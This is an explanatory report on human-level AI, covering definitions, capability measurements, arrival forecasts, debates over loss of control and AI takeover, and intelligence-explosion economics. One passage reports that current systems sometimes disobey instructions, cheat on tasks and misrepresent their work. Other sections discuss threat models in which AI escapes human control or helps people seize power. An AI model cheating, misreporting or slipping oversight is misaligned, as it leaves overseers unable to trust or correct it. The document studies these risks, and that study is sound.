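# Economic and geopolitical upheaval after human-level AI

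## Human-level AI and the period after it: terms and current standing

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people do, such as writing software, drafting contracts, reading medical scans or designing experiments. Researchers often call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), although they use different tests for it. No system met the definition at the start of December 2026. Many plans for advanced AI stop at the point when a system first meets it, but the larger economic and political consequences would come afterwards. AI that does research could speed up the development of better AI. Economic growth could rise far above its present rate, employers could replace very large numbers of workers, and power could shift between states.

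Economists, historians and AI researchers disagree about whether human-level AI would lead to economic and geopolitical upheaval, and how fast. Some of the disagreement is about words, because each definition of human-level AI implies a different starting point for the period after it.

### Tests of human-level ability

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in *Levels of AGI* that compares AI with skilled adults. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, lists the upper levels as "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (at least the 90th) and "Exceptional" (at least the 99th). The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so an Expert system in accounting would have to outperform nine in ten accountants. "Expert AGI" meets the Expert standard across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning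 new skills. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse use AGI in this sense in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). This is close to the definition of human-level AI as AI that can do nearly all skilled cognitive work.

Morris and colleagues classify systems only by what they can do. They don't consider how a system works, whether it is conscious or whether anyone uses it, since legal, ethical or safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use. A company could therefore own an Expert AGI for some time before it had any effect on economic statistics. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the scale treats generality as a yes-or-no property, and they propose five levels of breadth instead. Their objection has some force, because current systems are much better at some tasks than others.

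Other tests are less demanding. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems from 0% to 100% against that standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as its human baseline. A system could pass either test without being good at specialist work such as tax law.

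The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, uses a stricter test than Expert AGI. AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one would be enough to delay the date when AI passes.

Full automation of all work also includes physical jobs such as nursing, plumbing and harvesting. A developer can copy a finished program onto any number of existing computers, but someone has to build each robot, and before that the factory that makes it. So physical work might be automated years after cognitive work, though AI that is good at engineering could shorten the gap.

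Whether a given year falls after human-level AI depends on the definition. Suppose, for illustration, that AI matched a well-educated adult in 2028, reached Expert AGI in 2030, beat strong professionals in every desk occupation in 2035 and took over physical work in 2045. The year 2032 would then fall after human-level AI under the first two definitions and before it under the other two. Ordinary wages and growth in 2032 would refute a forecast of economic upheaval in the period after Expert AGI, but would provide no evidence about the period after full automation.

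### The transition and the years after

In the narrow sense, the transition is the run-up to human-level AI and its arrival. In the wide sense, it continues until the question of whether such AI will stay under human control is settled. That depends on whether the AI is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend and does not work against them. Capability does not guarantee alignment, and developers might run a human-level system for months or years before they knew whether it was aligned, so the wide transition can extend well past the arrival of human-level AI.

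"The years after" refers to the period, perhaps one or two decades long, that begins once human-level AI exists. This period follows the narrow transition and overlaps with the wide one. A struggle over control eighteen months after human-level AI arrives would belong to both the years after and the wide transition, so two people can disagree about which period matters more simply because they assign that struggle to different periods. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and reject an "all or nothing" view, which holds that if alignment fails, humanity loses power permanently, and if it succeeds, people use the aligned AI to solve their remaining problems. On that view, little of importance remains undecided once the wide transition is over.

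Superintelligence is a further stage, at which AI is far better than the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Nobody knows whether it would follow human-level AI, or how soon. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams reported his warning and also quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of superintelligence and thinks the danger comes from the people who control the software.

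Arguments about the years after lean heavily on compound growth. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

years. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, the doubling time is about 23 years. At 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, it is about 2.6 years. Ten years at 3% make an economy about a third larger; ten years at 30% make it almost fourteen times as large, which an economy growing at 3% would need some 89 years to match. A steady 30% is still exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. Some theories predict something stronger, a growth rate that itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

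### What AI could do in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI ability also uses doubling times. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. She guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was soon estimated at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set had few long tasks.

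METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year.

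Two independent analyses tested how literally to take these figures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by a given factor does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range the relation is nearly regular, and the leading models had passed that range before 2026, so the finding discounts their early gains more than their recent ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual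 people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single value, with the caveat that METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

A larger doubt is whether AI gains extend to work that calls for judgment. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR therefore included judgment tasks in its tests. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR nonetheless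 rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, against "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. Fast improvement from a low base would be consistent with both verdicts on evaluation design, despite the tension between them.

AI agents do less well in ordinary work than METR's time horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. This suggests that agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, while METR's tests put that length at about a week. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* corrects for this and estimates that AI completes 80% of real tasks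 that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes closest to testing human-level AI directly. Hong gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but whether the output is good enough is the right thing to test.

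AI has also contributed to results that no one had managed before. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. The next day two organisations behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the formal version, which is about 17 million lines long, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach. Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics beyond his command, and as of early December no human fully understood the proof.

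The same generation of systems helps to settle a famous conjecture and fails at routine office work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. These faults matter a good deal for the definition of human-level AI, because an employer can hand over a whole job only if nobody has to check every piece of it.

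### When forecasters expect human-level AI

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. It uses three milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Of the three, only TED-AI counts as human-level AI, and it well exceeds that level.

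*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) covered the Automated Coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covered the other two milestones. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, hosts a question about a "first general AI system" that must pass a set of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour adversarial conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person.

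| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, earlier late 2029 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher; TED-AI | Likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | AI that completes months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue; the extrapolation is tentative |
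| Metaculus | February 2025; July 2026 | First general AI system, robotics included | Mid-2030; October 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050; median superforecaster 2047 | Arrival before 2100, to which the panel gives an 80% chance |

Differences in definition explain less of this spread than one might expect. TED-AI must beat top experts, a stricter standard than the 90th percentile that the Institute's panel considered. Yet AI Futures gives roughly even odds that TED-AI will arrive by a date about two decades before the panel's median. The robotics tests may account for part of Metaculus's later date. Otherwise, the forecasts differ because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance.

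The forecasts also date from different times. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures group, still gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The largest single reason for the change by November was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. One estimate about one company is little evidence for such a large revision, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published hastily and may have made modelling errors. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

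The group's record gives reasons both to take its forecasts seriously and to treat them with caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That is a modest error for a forecast that many readers would have thought extravagant. Their older method converted METR's time horizons into a date for the Automated Coder, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to one, or whether any finite horizon would. In the spring Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he required from three years to one, largely because a new model impressed him.

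Naam thinks such forecasts rest on the wrong data. He estimates that the horizons people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the tasks AI reliably completes inside OpenAI. If real-world task length doubled every four months, as the benchmark has, it would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or only about twenty months. His case for much later dates therefore depends on a second claim, that reliable performance on real tasks is growing far more slowly than performance on benchmarks. The OpenAI figures from June to October support him, but they cover a few months at one company. Over the longer period from March to October, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 13% to 35%.

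## The claim that the years after matter more than the arrival

Some writers think the years after human-level AI arrives matter more than the arrival itself, which can mean three things. The first is that technology, the economy and the balance of power will change more in those years than in the run-up. The second is that events in those years will do more to determine how the long-term future goes. The third is that an hour or a dollar spent today on preparing for those years does more good than one spent on the arrival.

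Large changes are not always decisive. Suppose ten years of 30% growth followed human-level AI, but who controlled the proceeds depended entirely on how well developers had aligned the AI beforehand. Those years would bring enormous changes but decide almost nothing. Small events can also have lasting consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Outer Space Treaty has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. A successor could determine who owns resources beyond Earth without affecting economic growth for decades.

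Priority also depends on how much a given effort changes the odds of success. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping control of AI accounts for 70% of what is at stake and everything later accounts for 30%. Suppose also that a year's work would improve the odds on control by 0.01 percentage points, because many capable people already work on it, and the odds on the later problems by 0.05 points. Weighted by the stakes, that year would do about twice as much good on the later problems (30 × 0.05 = 1.5, compared with 70 × 0.01 = 0.7). Other numbers could reverse the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI is about to transform drug discovery, however much the drugs matter.

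### The argument in four premises

The most developed case for attending to the years after is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It stops short of ranking them above the arrival. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that preparation should cover much more than alignment, and their argument has four premises:

1. AI that can replace human researchers would greatly speed up technological progress, to a century's worth in a decade or less.
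2. Progress at that speed would force people to make many important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.
3. Keeping AI aligned would not settle those decisions.
4. People cannot leave all of them to later, more capable AI.

Researchers can test whether AI speeds up technology by measuring how much faster research goes when AI does the work, and how much of research has to wait on something other than thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes tests for telling a sharp break from ordinary progress. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight, which would be fairly direct evidence of a break. Another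 is whether simple scaling models still predict AI's performance, in which case AI would count as ordinary science. That test is much weaker, because a trend can be predictable and still very fast.

The claim about hard-to-reverse decisions needs historical evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the developments that force such decisions "grand challenges". Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons, concentration of power, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They cite Russia as an example of how long an early advantage can last. Russia enlarged its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws much of its power from that land. The overseas empires of Britain and France also depended partly on a technological lead, but most of their colonies became independent within a few decades of the Second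 World War. Anyone defending the claim therefore needs to explain which decisions last.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of the future on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperates. They count a development as a grand challenge if how it is handled changes expected value by at least 0.1% of that range. Nine developments that only just qualified would together account for about 1%, so a long list of challenges is not enough to show that the years after AI arrives matter more than controlling it.

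Whether alignment would settle these decisions depends partly on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI reliably does what its user intends, an aligned AI will help a would-be dictator who uses it. Dictators today rely on supporters who can desert them, and an automated army and civil service would remove that check. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If "aligned" instead meant acting for the good of everyone, far fewer problems would remain. A single plausible catastrophe involving obedient AI is enough to show that alignment does not settle everything, but how much it leaves unsettled depends on how likely such catastrophes are.

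The last premise requires evidence that some problems will arise, or some chances to solve them will pass, before people have AI that can help and that they trust.

The full conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who thought each one 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. That could still justify substantial preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparing to buying home insurance, and think society would lose little from much of it if no intelligence explosion came. Society would also face some of the same decisions at the ordinary pace of progress, with more time for each.

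### A century compressed into a decade

To show what such a speed-up would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 had instead arrived in the ten years after 1925. An event that happened in year *Y* moves to

1925 + (*Y* − 1925) / 10.

On this compressed timeline, the Moon landing of July 1969 takes place in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a quite different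 and far riskier course.

If every process in history ran ten times as fast, however, the same events would happen, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second version in which only technology accelerates, while people still think, learn and negotiate at their old speed and institutions keep their old schedules. Relative to the technology around them, it is as if everyone were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine is a small recent example of slow procedure. The key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

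The second version is more realistic but less forceful than the first. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours only if politics sped up along with technology. If people kept their ordinary pace, it would still last thirteen days and Kennedy would have as much time to think, but technology would advance by about as much as it normally does in four months. The danger would come from deadlines set by technology, such as a rival's approaching breakthrough or a weapon that leaves only minutes to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI advisers might significantly help leaders meet such deadlines, but the time a person needs to understand advice before acting on it would remain a limit.

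The thought experiment describes the consequences of a tenfold acceleration. Whether one will happen is a separate question, on which it offers no evidence.

### The view that control decides everything

On the all-or-nothing view, one problem outweighs all the others. The best-known recent statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They think that anyone who builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*). They limit the claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas.

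Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment by trial and error if they had enough attempts, as the pioneers of flight solved their problems, Steven Adler explains in a review of the book. When an early aeroplane crashed and killed its pilot, other people could improve the design, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares still want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, but not yet.

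If *p* is the probability that people permanently lose control, what they would later decide for themselves matters only in the remaining cases, so its importance is multiplied by 1 − *p*. Space law and the distribution of wealth keep a twentieth of the importance they would otherwise have if *p* is 95%, and nine tenths if it is 10%. Much of the disagreement about the years after is disagreement about *p*. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half put the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment through loss of control at 10% or more.

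The other half of the all-or-nothing view, that aligned AI would solve the remaining problems, does not follow from the danger of losing control. Someone could put *p* at 95% and still expect a serious risk of dictatorship in the other 5% of cases.

A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third question concerns the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. If that period is long, developers might get the extra attempts at alignment that Yudkowsky and Soares think they lack.

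### The view that there is no sharp break

The slowness of people and institutions can also be a reason to expect no upheaval at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse see slow institutions as a danger in a fast-changing world, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they are a large part of why the world will not change that fast.

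In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the same two writers reject the idea of an arrival. They argue that the Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else and its effects were immediate. With human-level AI, observers would disagree about whether a given system qualified, and the effects would not be immediate because they would depend on what people then did with it. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which people grant by letting the system act. On this view, "the years after" have no clear starting date, and a company's announcement of AGI would give governments no reason to change their plans.

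Kapoor and Narayanan make one exception for AI that improves itself without limit, which they say might cause some discontinuities in impact and which they want early warning of. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that they do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because many limits on AI lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. This reasoning is strongest for products that need customers, licences and retrained staff. It is weaker for a company that uses AI in its own laboratories, or an army that builds its own drones, since neither has to wait for wider society to adopt anything.

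Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggests making the disagreement more precise by having anyone who predicts a "phase change" name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why it would. One of her examples, fully automated AI research, is close to the exception that Kapoor and Narayanan allow. They note that either AGI or self-improving AI could come well before the other.

The two camps agree more about planning than about forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor see no use in imagining the world beyond the next stage of AI. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. They recommend resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen harms. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise think planners in 1925 could not have anticipated much of the following century, and they favour general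 improvements in decision-making alongside work on particular problems.

### Shulman, Leicht and Amodei

The researcher Carl Shulman makes some of the boldest claims about the size of the change in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview. He considers AI that matches top professionals while using as little energy as a human brain, about 20 watts. A cent's worth of electricity would then buy advice or research that costs hundreds of dollars today, and the supply of outstanding AI researchers would rise from about 10,000 to 10 million or more. A country that delayed could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as large as its own, and could lose its power to them. If he is right, a delay of a few years, normally a minor policy choice, could be one of the hard-to-reverse decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse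 have in mind.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that the greatest danger lies between the widespread use of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence. He assumes that this interval will probably last years, and says that his argument does not suit those who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. Governments would make their most important choices about superintelligence during this interval, just when job losses, unequal access to AI and overwhelmed institutions made sound policy hardest. Yet he advises against writing detailed superintelligence policy now, because too little is known about the systems or their risks. He would rather work on labour policy, wider access to AI and governments' ability to understand it.

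Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats the arrival of advanced AI and its aftermath as a single ordeal. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls it a "rite of passage" that will test whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. His "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and millions of copies could work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which is above this report's threshold for human-level AI. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He stresses that the risks may not materialise and favours limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger.

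| Writer | Expected change | What the outcome mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technology in a decade or less | Alignment and many other decisions |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Loss of control by default | Whether people can control the first superintelligence |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Profound, but over decades | How people deploy AI |
| Shulman, in the 80,000 Hours interview | Economies up to 1,000 times as large | For a country, how soon it joins in |
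| Leicht | Political disruption, then possibly superintelligence | Policy made between the two |
| Amodei | Almost unimaginable power | Whether institutions are mature enough to handle it |

### Where loss of control belongs

Part of this disagreement depends on where the transition ends. If people lost control of AI during an intelligence explosion, the loss would fall in the years after the transition under a narrow definition, but would end the transition under a broad one.

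The choice of reading can change the comparison greatly. If 10% of the long-term outcome depends on events before human-level AI, 60% on whether people keep control during the explosion, and 30% on everything else that follows, then the years after decide 90% of the outcome on the narrow reading and 30% on the wide one. The figures differ only because the narrow reading counts keeping control as part of the years after. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that the years after are decisive on the narrow reading, since the superintelligence they fear would probably come after human-level AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count AI takeover among the challenges of the explosion, which makes the claim easier to defend but less distinctive.

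The wide reading also has a problem, because other struggles may take place before the question of control is settled. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of people using AI to seize power to come earlier than the risk of AI seizing it for itself, since a takeover is easier when the AI has willing human allies who already hold some power. A coup by people using AI would fall within the wide transition even if every AI involved did exactly what its users wanted. Sorting events by date therefore groups alignment with some problems it cannot solve. Comparing keeping control of AI with all the other decisions, whenever they arise, comes closer to what MacAskill and Moorhouse and their critics disagree about.

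## The intelligence explosion: AI that improves AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Researchers now mostly use the term to mean AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. If an explosion followed human-level AI, superintelligence could come soon afterwards, and governments would not have the years in between that Leicht expects.

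Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Each machine might improve on its predecessor by less than the one before, until progress almost stops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection in economic terms, arguing that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds back the process.

The process is also commonly called "recursive self-improvement", but METR (2026) points out in a research note that this term has several incompatible meanings. Some people use it for any contribution that AI makes to better AI, in which case it began years ago. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people.

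### The software loop

Most of the debate concerns software, which here means everything that goes into an AI system except the chips, including training methods, data, code and ways of running the finished model. If an AI could do the work of an expert AI researcher, its developer could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that OpenAI could run 2 million to 200 million copies, while leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models in one test of research skill produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives about 20 million copies, and the range allows for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would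 cost about as much to run as today's systems. OpenAI would also have to stop serving customers to use all that capacity for research.

These automated researchers would look for better software. Some discoveries would make AI cheaper to run, so the same computers could hold more researchers. Others would make each copy more capable. The developer could put the improved system to work almost immediately, and the next round would start with a larger or better workforce. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a small real example. It found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

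Older technologies also help improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design new computer chips, for example. But people still do most of the work, so better tools speed up only part of it. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

### When the loop speeds up

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers because earlier researchers had already made the easier discoveries. An AI workforce would therefore have to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of its work. Researchers measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

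The simplest case assumes that AI does all the research, that the stock of computers stays fixed and that twice as many researchers work exactly twice as fast. For software to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

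If *r* is 1.5, each doubling requires 1.59 times as much work as the last but takes 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the fourth takes six months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling requires 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long, so the fourth takes almost two and a half years. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

If *r* stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. Nobody expects that, because software will eventually approach physical limits, *r* will fall below 1 and progress will slow. The formula can only describe a phase of growth, though one that could last long enough to change AI enormously.

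Researchers can apply the same test to computer chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a loop in which AI designs better chips and manufacturing methods from one in which AI and robots build more chip factories. They estimate that, if people do not deliberately slow progress, the software loop has about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, the chip design loop about 65% and the chip production loop about 80%. Loops that operate together reinforce one another because their *r* values add up. They put the chance for all three together at about 90%.

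These odds depend heavily on judgment, and Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note. To estimate *r* for chip design, they started from about 5 for all research spending and cut it to 3 because they assumed human thinking makes up 60% of that spending. They then doubled it because better chips also allow more capable AI, and finally lowered it to 4 because designers have already made the easiest improvements. Chip production is the most likely of the three to accelerate, but it is slow because new chips require manufacturing and construction that take years. An explosion within months would have to come mainly from software, where the odds are lowest.

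### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, *r* was 1.5. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 essay *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Its central values for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

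In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares these results with his own estimate and with those in two other papers, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals, while Tadepalli gives a 95% interval.

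| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI at a fixed standard | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

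Most central values are above 1, but only the language-model range excludes values below it. The evidence therefore favours acceleration only weakly.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would become if the central estimates were right. They write *r* as λ/β, where λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to additional researchers and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Under full automation, each doubling of software would multiply the pace by 2^(λ − β), or about 1.31, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent rate for training efficiency. After nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

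A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Tadepalli and Whitfill and Wu assume that progress becomes at most twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. More duplication would therefore delay the acceleration but would not prevent it, whereas an *r* below 1 would rule it out. The calculation is conservative in another respect, since it starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial jump when millions of automated researchers join the work.

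The historical data also have serious weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in a field. Defining the field too narrowly leaves out outsiders who contributed to it, while defining it too broadly includes people who did not. Most estimates track the computing power needed to *train* a model to a given standard, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to *run* one.

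The most worrying problem is that computing power grew very fast over the same period. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in very large models. Tadepalli cites an analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Excluding the changes whose benefits depended on scale, the gain was only about 2.6-fold. A software explosion would have to happen on a roughly fixed stock of computers, so estimates from the years of rapid growth could be far too high.

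Other omissions make estimates of *r* too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and the possibility that a more capable AI could make discoveries that no number of weaker ones could. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested this kind of equation on growth of a few per cent a year, well below the rates in an explosion.

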